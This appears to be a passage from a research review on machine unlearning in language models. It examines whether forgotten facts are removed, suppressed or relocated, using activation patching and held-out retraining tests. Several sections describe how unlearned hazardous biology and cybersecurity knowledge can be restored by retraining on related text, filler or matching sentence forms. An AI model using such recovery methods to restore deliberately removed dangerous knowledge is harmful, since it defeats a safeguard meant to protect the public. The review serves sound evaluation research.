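Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, translate the neuroscientific criteria for an engram into a method for finding a concept in a network's weights. The engram must respond to that concept and not to others, reproduce the internal activity that goes with it, supply the ability when added and remove it when subtracted. For a layer with weights $W$, they calculate

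$$W^{+} = W\,\Sigma^{+}\,(\Sigma^{+} + \Sigma^{-})^{\dagger}$$

where $\Sigma^{+}$ summarises the layer's inputs for the target concept, $\Sigma^{-}$ summarises its inputs for everything else, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised form of matrix inversion. Subtracting $W^{+}$ for one kind of object from an image classifier reduced its accuracy on that kind and left the others largely intact. Kwon and colleagues calculate the engram once, from the finished weights. To look for relocation, someone would have to calculate it before and after unlearning and compare the layers.

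Kim and Choi (2026) study accidental forgetting in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*. When they taught a model with eight billion weights a series of classification tasks, its accuracy on the first task fell from 97.5% to zero after it learned one more. Their remedy is a temporary "hippocampus" that records which directions in each layer's input earlier tasks used and limits later changes along them. In a smaller model without this protection, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about 80 points. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information from hidden states, could still tell the old categories apart, although a probe from the protected model could not.

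Kim and Choi interpret this mainly as a loss of access. The information may have stayed in the final layer in a different form, although a newly trained probe can also learn some distinctions from its own training examples. Kim and Choi don't report whether the information moved between layers.

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms short-term and long-term forgetting to image generators. Some erased concepts returned after training on a few pictures, while others were much harder to restore. The paper suggests that the harder cases involve "relocating" the concept's representation. Here "relocating" means that the model represents the concept as something with a different meaning, not that it stores the concept in another part of the network.

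Two other papers make looser comparisons, which are closer to suppression than to systems consolidation. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likens unlearning to people deliberately suppressing a memory and to changing a memory after recalling it. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) draws on a theory in which a memory can be forgotten because it is activated more weakly, without being erased.

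### Signatures of the four outcomes

To test for relocation, an experimenter needs to examine the network before and after fine-tuning, and then intervene. One useful intervention is to reset only layer 20 to its weights from before fine-tuning, then try to recover the fact by every available method. The old layer may not work well with the new ones, so the experimenter must also check that the reset model still answers unrelated questions.

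Loss of detail is a more doubtful sign of relocation. *Temporal Flexibility of Systems Consolidation and the Synaptic Occupancy/Reset Theory (SORT)* suggests that declining precision could indicate how far a fear memory has moved from the hippocampus. By analogy, "Ghent" might become "somewhere in Belgium" after relocation. But incomplete removal could have the same result, so the table does not include loss of detail.

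| Outcome | "Ghent" in layer 12 after fine-tuning | "Ghent" in layer 20 | Predicted effect of resetting layer 20 | Nearest animal finding or theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Absent | Absent before and after | The fact remains unrecoverable | No clear example in the fear experiments |
| Suppression | Present | Absent before; new inhibition possible after | The answer returns if layer 20 was inhibiting it | Extinguished fear that comes back |
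| Relocation | Absent | Absent before, present after | The fact becomes unrecoverable | Transfer to the cortex in standard consolidation theory |
| Prior duplication | Absent | Present before and after | The fact remains recoverable | Prefrontal cells that join the memory on the first day |

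## Mapping stored facts before and after fine-tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mapped where models store facts before and after post-training. Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The researchers compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two tuned versions of each: the finished assistant, and a version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

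### A map built from true and false statements

Du and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the answer. They paired true statements with false ones that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model reads four labelled examples and then the statement, and has to judge it TRUE or FALSE. For each pair, the researchers did the following:

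1. They ran the model on the true statement and saved the hidden state at every layer and token.
2. They ran it on the false statement, but replaced the hidden state at one layer and one token with the saved one.
3. They recorded how far the model now leaned towards TRUE, and repeated the process for every other layer and token.

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities:

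$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Suppose the model gives TRUE a probability of 10% for the Seattle statement, and 80% after a state from the Paris run is copied in. FALSE has the remaining probability in both cases. The score rises from −2.2 to 1.4, so the copied state contained something that the judgement depends on.

Averaging the scores over all pairs gives one map per model, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Patching had a strong effect only at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. The maps of the base and tuned models were very similar. The table gives the range of correlations between them over seven sets of statements about cities, the sizes of numbers, Spanish words and miscellaneous facts.

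| Maps compared | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Largest difference at any one position, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base and assistant | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Llama, base and supervised version | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Mistral, base and assistant | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.4 |
| Mistral, base and supervised version | 0.968 | 0.997 | 0.5 |

The last row leaves out one failed case, which had a correlation of −0.08. The supervised Mistral model handled negated statements about Spanish words so badly that it gave TRUE an average probability of 78% when the statement was false. Almost any patch therefore seemed to work, which made the map uninformative.

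One of the seven sets came from the data used to train the supervised versions, and included facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. The correlation for that set was about 0.997 for both models. So repeating a fact during fine-tuning doesn't seem to move it, at least when the model probably knew it already.

### Changes that the maps could miss

Nobody fine-tuned these models to lose the facts, so the experiment is a baseline for unlearning rather than a test of it. If a map changed a great deal during unlearning, fine-tuning in general would be unlikely to explain the change.

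The method also hides small changes. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues divided each map's range of scores into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to zero and gave the upper ten values from 0.1 to 1. If the scores ran from −6 to 4, everything below −1 would become zero. A patch at layer 20 whose score rose from −5 to −1.5 after fine-tuning would then show no change, even though the probability of TRUE would have risen from under 1% to about 18%. A weak new copy of a fact could produce a change like that. The many positions that are zero in both maps also tend to push the correlation up, and it stayed above 0.96 even where single positions differed by half the scale. Averaging a map over hundreds of facts would also make it hard to detect a change in just a handful of them, which is often all that developers want a model to lose.

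Part of each map doesn't depend on stored facts. The paired statements differ only in the city, so copying the states of the city's name in the lowest layers is nearly the same as replacing the word "Seattle" with "Paris". Any model that can do the task should show an effect in those layers, wherever it stores facts about geography.

In higher layers, patching is harder to interpret because hidden states accumulate. The state at layer 12 contains everything the first 12 layers have added, so a successful patch shows that the information had arrived by then, but not which weights supplied it. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) also object that a patch overwrites whatever was in the state before, and they consider the method ill-suited to finding facts learned in fine-tuning. They instead copied selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original model. Some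 facts needed two pathways together, one that adds information while the model reads the name and one that retrieves it just before the answer. For other facts, either pathway was enough alone, so disabling one would leave the fact available through the other, as in prior duplication.

Du and colleagues also patched states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and develops new ones. Developing new representations doesn't require moving facts to another layer, because the tuned model could represent the same fact differently in the same layer.

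Mixing two models can also produce behaviour that neither has alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports patching between the base and supervised versions of a model called Apertus. On a test with textbook summaries, the base model scored 0.43 and the supervised one −0.04. Patching some of the supervised model's states at layer 12 into the base model lowered its score to −0.48, well below either model's own score. A failed patch between models is therefore weak evidence about what either model stores.

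Post-training did change how the models refuse requests. Du and colleagues looked for a *refusal direction*, a pattern in the hidden states that makes the model refuse. Removing the Llama assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the direction found in the base model only cut them to 95%. The direction that separates true from false statements, however, carried over from the base model with little loss. If post-training suppressed knowledge, we would expect roughly this combination of new refusal behaviour and largely unchanged knowledge.

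### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

Hong and colleagues studied LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B after unlearning. They chose ten familiar subjects for each model, such as Harry Potter, Star Wars and the Olympic Games. The unlearning used thousands of passages about these subjects from OLMo's pretraining data and a public replica of LLaMA's. They applied gradient difference and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

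They then tried to undo the unlearning by restoring one component at a time to its original state, in five neighbouring layers at once. The components were the coefficients $m$ and value vectors $W_V$ of the MLP blocks, and the outputs of the attention blocks. Their measure of success is the *Knowledge Recovery Score*:

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Loss}_{\text{restored}}}{\text{Loss}_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

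Each loss is the mean squared difference between a model's logits and the original model's, averaged over 30 tokens and ten questions per subject. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. If the unlearned model's loss is 5 and restoring a component reduces it to 1, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The score is 1 if the restored model's logits match the original's exactly, and 0 if restoring the component leaves the loss unchanged.

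| Restored component | Score | Score when the other components stay as unlearning left them |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Above 0.3 | Up to about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best | Does not apply |

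Restoring attention in one layer also changes the coefficients of every MLP block above it, because it changes their input. The right-hand column shows the results when Hong and colleagues prevented this. Attention then contributed little, so most of the unlearning effect seems to lie in the coefficients of the last few layers.

Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it, which would be suppression. They also found that during unlearning, the models' answers to unrelated questions changed along with their answers about the target subjects. This fits their account, because adjusting the last layers' coefficients could easily have such broad effects.

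### Patches that may contain the answer

The near-zero score for value vectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because restoring a vector contributes nothing while its coefficient is zero. If fine-tuning had erased the value vector for "Ghent" and also brought its coefficient to zero, the score would be the same as if the vector had never changed.

The opposite experiment provides better evidence. When the researchers restored the coefficients but kept the unlearned model's own value vectors, the models largely recovered, so those vectors must still work. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reports that another paper by Yihuai Hong and others found traces of the knowledge after unlearning without using patching, by translating value vectors directly into the tokens they make more likely.

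But a vector that favours "Ghent" doesn't by itself encode the fact that Lindqvist was born there, since a model needs such a vector to write about Ghent at all. The link to Lindqvist lies in whatever produces a high coefficient for that vector when her name comes up. Hong and colleagues took their coefficients from the original model, which had already computed the answer. By the last layers, those coefficients may do little more than make a model output "Ghent", and they might work just as well in a model that had never been trained on text about Lindqvist.

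Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this control in *TULIP*. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, which lets researchers decide exactly what a model has learned. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the authors and another on all except those in the forget set. The second copy predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers, presumably because much of the wording is easy to guess. They then replaced the second copy's hidden state at the last token with the first copy's state from the same layer. When that layer was a suitable one, the second copy predicted every token correctly.

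Patching in a single hidden state can therefore make a model produce an answer it never learned. The comparison with Hong and colleagues' work isn't exact, since a whole hidden state contains more than a set of coefficients. Patching is also almost certain to work at the very top of the network, where few layers remain to change the answer. However, the layer at which patching started to work varied widely between tokens, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the answer is often complete at an intermediate layer.

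This leaves two possible explanations for the high recovery scores, and the scores can't distinguish between them. The unlearned model may still connect Lindqvist with Ghent in its weights, or it may have lost the connection and kept only the ability to output "Ghent" when another model supplies the answer. The score also compares the logits of all tokens, so a model could score well by returning to its old style of answering while still getting some names wrong.

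Kim and colleagues' own unlearning method is more directly relevant to relocation. For each token, it finds the layer where the answer first becomes readable and trains the model to remove the answer from the hidden state there. When they applied the same training at an earlier layer, the model forgot less, which they suggest is because later layers could still recover the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the later layers learned to do this during unlearning or could already do so.

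### Comparison with a model that never knew the fact

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by patching in the other direction, from the unlearned model into the original. If a patched state still contains the fact, the original model should be able to use it and keep predicting the answer. Otherwise, the probability of the answer should drop.

The original model may recover part of the answer by itself, since its later layers can look back at Lindqvist's name. Lee and colleagues allow for this by repeating the patch with states from a third model, trained without the forget set. For each layer, they divide one drop by the other:

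$$\text{Erasure}_\ell = \frac{\text{drop in log-probability with states from the unlearned model}}{\text{drop in log-probability with states from the never-taught model}}$$

They limit the ratio to between 0 (fact intact) and 1 (as absent as in the never-taught model). They then average it over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the never-taught model's states made a larger difference.

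In one example, a model was trained with DPO to output "I don't know" instead of the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, the never-taught model's states lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.30, while the unlearned model's states lowered it by only 0.30. The ratio was 0.23, and the average over all layers was 0.21, so most of the information remained. A common shortcut called the *logit lens*, which reads a middle layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer, gave 0.80 for the same example, apparently because unlearning had changed the form of the states enough to make a direct reading fail.

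Lee and colleagues applied the measure to 150 unlearned versions of a Llama model with one billion weights. In the best version of each method, as judged by other criteria, erasure ranged from 0.25 for simple training on "I don't know" answers to 0.87 for UNDIAL, with gradient difference at 0.52 and NPO at 0.62. As a check on the scale, models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00.

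So fine-tuning does not seem to leave every fact in place, and its effect depends heavily on the method. Hong and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion partly because they studied different kinds of facts. Lee and colleagues' models had recently learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, whereas Harry Potter appears throughout the pretraining data of any large model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* cites recent work suggesting that facts learned in these two ways may respond differently to unlearning.

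This measure would not identify relocation either. Suppose "Ghent" moved from layer 12 to layer 20 and the new copy were active. The ratio would be near 1 from layer 12 to layer 19, and near 0 from layer 20 upwards. Prior duplication would give the same pattern, because the original model's states already contain "Ghent" from layer 12 upwards, so we could not tell whether layer 20 added it again. An inactive copy would not appear in the hidden states, though retraining the model on other forgotten facts might make it appear.

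### Unlearning in several languages

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that unlearning changes hidden states mostly in the last third of the layers. Its researchers translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the invented authors in one language. They then used DPO to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about a few of those authors, and compared its hidden states for the same questions before and after this step. Chinese was a partial exception, with a somewhat larger change in the earlier layers. In a second analysis, the Chinese states from before and after unlearning formed separate clusters as early as layer 10.

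The general pattern agrees with Hong and colleagues' results for late coefficients. But the change in the states of late layers may come from changes to weights in earlier layers. The training could alter every weight in the model, and a small difference in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones.

The same paper reports a recovery experiment that avoids the main weakness of Hong and colleagues' patches. The researchers made the fine-tuned model unlearn a different group of authors and measured the average shift this caused in its hidden states. They then subtracted that shift from the hidden states of the model that had unlearned the original group. The shift came from other authors, so it could not have contained the missing answers, yet subtracting it restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma2-9B. Random shifts of the same size helped much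 less.

This is strong evidence that the facts that came back had not been removed. The researchers used the forget set to choose the strength of the intervention, so they present the figures as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover. The experiment doesn't show where the surviving facts are stored. A suppressed copy in a new location might return in the same way, but suppression of the original copy explains the result with fewer assumptions.

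Another result is evidence against the idea that unlearning acts only on the last layers. A model fine-tuned in Turkish scored 11 out of 100 when asked about the forget-set authors in English. Unlearning in English cut its score on the Turkish questions from 99 to about 44. The last layers are thought to turn a shared representation into words of a particular language, so a change confined to English output should not have affected the Turkish answers. At least part of the change must affect something the two languages share.

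### Where fine-tuning puts new facts

If unlearning stored a fact somewhere new, studies of how models learn new facts might suggest where to look. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models could answer at most about 6% of the questions about these facts before training and at least 97% afterwards.

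The models were much worse at combining the facts. For example, a model might learn that the embryo expresses a protein called IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets this protein. It then had to name the drug that targets the proteins the embryo expresses. The models scored between 5% and 18% on questions like this.

Dai and colleagues then patched each model with its own states. While the model processed a two-step question, they copied the hidden state of the first item named in it ("embryo" in the example) from one layer into another, trying every pair of layers. With the most effective pair, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 11% to 54%, compared with 29% when it was asked to reason step by step and 18% when the copied state came from an unrelated fact.

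The patches that worked best copied a state from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning first stores new facts in early and late layers, which is enough for direct recall, while the model combines facts in the middle layers. Choosing the best layers after seeing the results makes the gains look larger than a fixed choice would. Like the other patching experiments, this one doesn't identify which weights store the facts.

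The researchers followed two examples through training. Soon after the model had memorised the facts, patching worked for a few pairs of layers, and it worked for more pairs as training continued. In one example, the model eventually answered the two-step question without a patch. In the other, the number of pairs stopped growing before the model could do this, apparently because a model that already recalls a fact has almost no loss left to drive further changes. Fine-tuning did make information available in more of the network here, but unlike gradient difference, it rewarded the model for giving the fact.

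Dai and colleagues also spread the information deliberately, by adding a term to the loss that trains a middle layer to match the state of a later one. Accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, with no loss of direct recall. The later layer trains the middle one much as the hippocampus trains the cortex in McClelland and colleagues' account of consolidation. This creates a second copy of the information, since nothing in the added term removes it from the later layer.

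These results suggest looking for a relocated fact in the early and late layers and asking the model for it directly, since a newly written copy might not help with two-step questions. They also make TOFU a less certain guide to facts learned in pretraining, which may start out in different layers. Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by using networks in which they already know where facts are stored.

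## Recovering forgotten facts by retraining on other facts

Activation patching can carry an answer into a model that never had it, so a successful patch doesn't prove that the unlearned model still has the fact. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and then testing it on others. If the facts are independent, any answer the model recovers must already have been in the weights.

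### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal using the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. Now imagine a history in which it was 1949, every training text gave that year, and the developers trained the model and unlearned the fact in the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two histories. They may differ by chance, because training is partly random, but not because the answer was different. In symbols:

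$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the set of weights after the original training, and $U$ is the unlearning process. $I$ is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the two years were equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit of information. If someone could name the right year 90% of the time by studying the unlearned weights, those weights would contain at least 0.53 bits about the answer, so unlearning would not have removed the fact.

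The definition applies only to questions whose answers nobody could realistically guess. For example, anyone with general knowledge can tell that the World Health Organization was not founded a million years ago, and an unlearning method should not have to remove that ability.

Even so, this standard is hard to meet. Gradient ascent on "1948" might push the probability of that year far below the probability of 1949 or 1950. The model would never output the right answer, but anyone who noticed the unusually low probability could infer the answer from it.

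The formula applies to the weights as a whole and doesn't measure where information is stored. Mutual information is above zero after suppression, relocation or prior duplication, so the definition distinguishes removal from these three outcomes but doesn't distinguish them from one another.

### The held-out retraining test

Calculating the mutual information directly would mean training a large model many times with different answers, so Deeb and Roger estimate whether it is high. Suppose the forget set contains the birthplaces of several hundred invented architects, including Lindqvist. After unlearning, an experimenter retrains the model on most of the other birthplaces and then asks about hers. Learning that another architect was born in Oslo gives no information about where Lindqvist was born. But if unlearning mainly trained the model to withhold birthplaces, retraining it to give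 some of them should make it give the rest.

Many earlier tests retrained models on the forgotten facts themselves and measured how quickly the models recovered them. Those results are hard to interpret without knowing how quickly a model would learn the same facts for the first time.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Dataset | What it covers | When the model learned it |
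|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects, grouped into categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and years of birth | Fine-tuning, just before unlearning |

WMDP is a standard test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Many of its questions overlap, so Deeb and Roger filtered it from 3,260 questions to 785.

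The researchers retrained each unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They did this twice, with different test facts each time, tried six learning rates, and reported the best results. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because a method that works in only one format hasn't removed the fact.

They tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, *RMU* (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), and *random incorrect answer*. RMU disrupts the hidden states in some layers when the model processes forget-set text, and is meant to preserve them for other text. Random incorrect answer trains the model on sentences that give wrong answers. For the main results, they allowed unlearning to reduce accuracy on the retained material by no more than 5%.

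### Most pretrained facts come back

Deeb and Roger measure success with a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Guessing contributes to this figure, since it alone gives 25% on questions with four options. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores would still leave the unlearned model with more than 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

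On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back many of the dates. Retraining also often recovered facts when unlearning had used no retain loss, so in those cases the facts can't have survived because the retain loss moved them elsewhere in the model.

However, the model may be able to infer some of the pretrained facts from what it kept. One Years question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. A model that has forgotten the date could still infer it if it associates his accession with Franco's death in 1975. Retraining might encourage such inferences, and the recovery rate would count them as surviving facts.

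### Most of the invented birthdays do not

For the Random Birthdays dataset, the recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference and random incorrect answers, which is close to what complete removal would produce. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score on the test questions was 31.2%. If the original model answered 98% of them correctly, that score would correspond to a recovery rate of about 32%.

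The control's score is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it is the best result from several learning rates and training lengths. The control confirms that the retraining facts reveal little or nothing about the test facts.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for the birthdays, that retraining recovered the information whichever method was used. Its dataset accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger found the mistake because of a reviewer's question, and when they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. They also have only one fine-tuned dataset, so the size of the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts is uncertain.

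There is other evidence for a difference, though. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that process both images and text, after fine-tuning the models on the invented examples. When they applied NPO with identical settings, performance on the invented examples fell sharply within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. Because the experiment measured only how quickly answers disappeared, it doesn't show whether anything remained in the weights.

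### Age, exposure and a way back

The pattern resembles the temporal gradient in rats, in which an old fear survives hippocampal damage and a new one does not. The pretrained facts, which are older, survive unlearning better. One could conclude, perhaps wrongly, that facts in a language model consolidate with age.

But the two groups also differ in how often and how variously they were stated. The date of a famous event probably appears thousands of times in pretraining text, in many wordings, while the birthdays appeared in a few similar sentences during a short round of fine-tuning. Repetition could strengthen a fact or give the model several ways to retrieve it. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar effect in rats, where repeated training sessions protected even a recent fear memory.

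Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and repeated some of them ten times as often as the others. Both groups appeared throughout training, so they differed in exposure but not in age. The researchers then trained the models to stop answering questions about some of the people. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups. When the researchers instead gave the model the beginning of a biography, it completed the employer's name about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group.

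Krishnan and colleagues found the same tendency for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. The difference can therefore arise without a difference in age. However, the extra copies of the invented biographies used newly chosen sentence templates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more exposures from the effect of more varied wording. It also didn't test retraining.

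A fact may even weaken just because the model learned it long ago. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted selected texts at different stages of pretraining in models with one billion weights. The finished models had not memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. They remembered texts better when these appeared only in the last quarter than when the same texts were spread over the whole of training. If old facts usually survive in language models, it is probably because the training data keeps repeating them.

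Chew and colleagues propose another explanation. Restoring a model's weights from before fine-tuning removes the invented facts it has just learned and keeps its earlier knowledge. Pretrained facts have no similarly convenient set of earlier weights to restore, and they share weights with much else that the model should keep. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough forgetting must then damage other knowledge. Deeb and Roger similarly suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

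To separate these explanations, researchers could insert invented facts into pretraining and control when, how often and in how many wordings each one appears. They would then unlearn all the facts in the same way and apply the held-out retraining test. The informative comparisons would be:

| Groups of invented facts | What stays the same | What greater recovery in the second group would support |
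|---|---|---|
| Seen only late in training, or only early | Number of exposures and wording | Protection by age |
| Seen 16 times, or 256 times | Timing and wording | Protection by exposure |
| Seen 16 times in one wording, or once in each of 16 wordings | Timing and number of exposures | Protection by redundancy |

Wei and colleagues have released much of the necessary material. The training data for their models includes invented biographies that appear up to 256 times, and separate versions of the models vary when the biographies appear or how they are worded. The main difficulty is that a model may lose the early facts before anyone tries to unlearn them. Researchers would have to compare facts that the early and late models recall equally well before unlearning, or they could mistake weak learning for successful unlearning.

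### A case where the fact must still be there

To check whether the test detects facts that unlearning has hidden rather than removed, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts remained. They fine-tuned it on random birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze those layers, which preserved whatever they had learned, and applied gradient difference to the second half.

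They also made the hiding selective by using other random birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to withhold some people's birthdays and give others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retain set. After retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays, the model answered 83% of the held-out questions correctly. That is below the original 98% but close to its accuracy on the retain set, so the shortfall may reflect general damage rather than missing facts.

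Gradient difference therefore affected similar facts very differently. Most of the birthdays did not return when training could change the whole network, but they did when it could change only the later layers. This fits the idea that gradient difference can erase a recently learned fact if it can change the weights that store it, and otherwise blocks the fact later in the network. The comparison is imperfect because the artificial case required an extensive search for settings that worked, and even then took several attempts.

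Failure to recover facts is less informative than success, because retraining might miss facts that a model hides separately, for example in different layers, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Suppose unlearning left "Ghent" in layer 20 and another architect's birthplace in layer 9, and a different mechanism suppressed each. Retraining the model on the other birthplace might do nothing to recover "Ghent". Random birthdays could therefore have shown low recovery because they were hidden separately, rather than removed. The test could miss relocation for the same reason if each fact moved to a different place.

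A successful test doesn't show where the facts are stored either. In the artificial case, the experimenters could not have located the birthdays from the score of 83%. They knew where the birthdays were because they had controlled which layers could learn them.

### The form of the retraining sentences

Recovery also depends on how the retraining sentences are written. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, reported that retraining works best with text on the same topic as the forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that BLUR gave some sets of text more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, same-topic text lost most of its advantage. Meaningless Latin filler restored a model's knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as passages about Harry did.

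The paper then compared topic and sentence form directly, using TOFU's invented authors. The forgotten facts were the full names of a few authors, which the questions asked for by giving details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set asked other things about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the forgotten questions. To measure how closely two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ match, the researchers used

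$$\text{Similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. "Born in Oslo" and "born in Rome" differ by four changes over 12 characters, so they score 0.67. The questions about different authors scored 0.45 on average when compared with the forgotten questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

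In one comparison, 23 steps of retraining on questions about other authors brought back 80% of the forgotten names, while 23 steps on questions about the forgotten authors brought back none. The comparison covered at most ten names, but the researchers found the same tendency with three unlearning methods. A model that had never learned about the forgotten authors produced none of the names after retraining on either set of questions, so the answers must have survived unlearning.

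The form of a sentence matters because most answers in the forget set began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning lowered the probability of this shared wording more than the probability of the names. When the researchers supplied the opening phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any retraining. The suppression was very shallow, since the model had mostly just stopped producing the opening phrase.

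*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that unlearning worked better when the forget set contained the same questions in varied wordings. After 50 steps of unlearning, neither retraining nor supplying the opening phrase brought the names back. Those facts might be gone, or they might still be stored in a form that neither test can recover.

The form of the retraining text also mattered for facts learned in pretraining. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter, the researchers retrained it on questions about other stories, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?". The model regained much of its ability to answer ten similarly worded questions about Harry Potter. Retraining on passages about Harry had little effect, although they contained full or partial answers to five of the questions.

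In another test, the forget set included part of a biochemistry review about an enzyme called ACE. The researchers replaced the passage's key terms with nonsense, such as "the meadow lattice", and retrained the model on the altered passage. The model's answers to five questions about the original passage recovered almost completely. Nonsense written in the form of the test questions worked less well, so resembling the text used for unlearning seems to matter more than resembling the questions. But the altered passage still mentioned ACE by name, so the experiment did not entirely separate the effect of form from that of topic.

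In Deeb and Roger's test, the retraining facts match the test facts fairly well in form because both come from the same dataset. A mismatch in form is therefore unlikely to explain why retraining did not recover the random birthdays. But an experimenter who retrained a model only on loosely related prose could easily mistake suppressed facts for removed ones.

### Comparisons across methods

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied models that had been made to forget knowledge using methods related to RMU. Fine-tuning on a few forgotten or closely related examples fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Latin filler did restore knowledge of Harry Potter, perhaps because that model had been made to forget by a different method. In *Beyond Forgetting*, retraining on biology could also restore knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology examples don't teach cybersecurity, so the same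 mechanism was probably suppressing both.

Accuracy can also rise because retraining repairs broader damage from unlearning, which sometimes leaves a model unable to produce sensible text. Almost any further training may repair such damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four models and found that methods with similar scores for forgetting could change a model in very different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, about ten-thousandfold on hazardous text and about a hundredfold on harmless text from the same fields, but did not change it on unrelated text. Retraining such a model on biology could raise its score partly by repairing how it handles biology text in general.

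The researchers also measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of each model's loss to its weights. For a given text, they squared the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight and compared the results before and after unlearning. In the same Llama model, three methods changed this sensitivity by less than 0.1% on the hazardous text, so they had barely affected how the model handled it. RMU changed it by about 7% on hazardous text, 6% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% on unrelated text. A large change shows that unlearning altered the model, but Ataee and Triantafillou note that it doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

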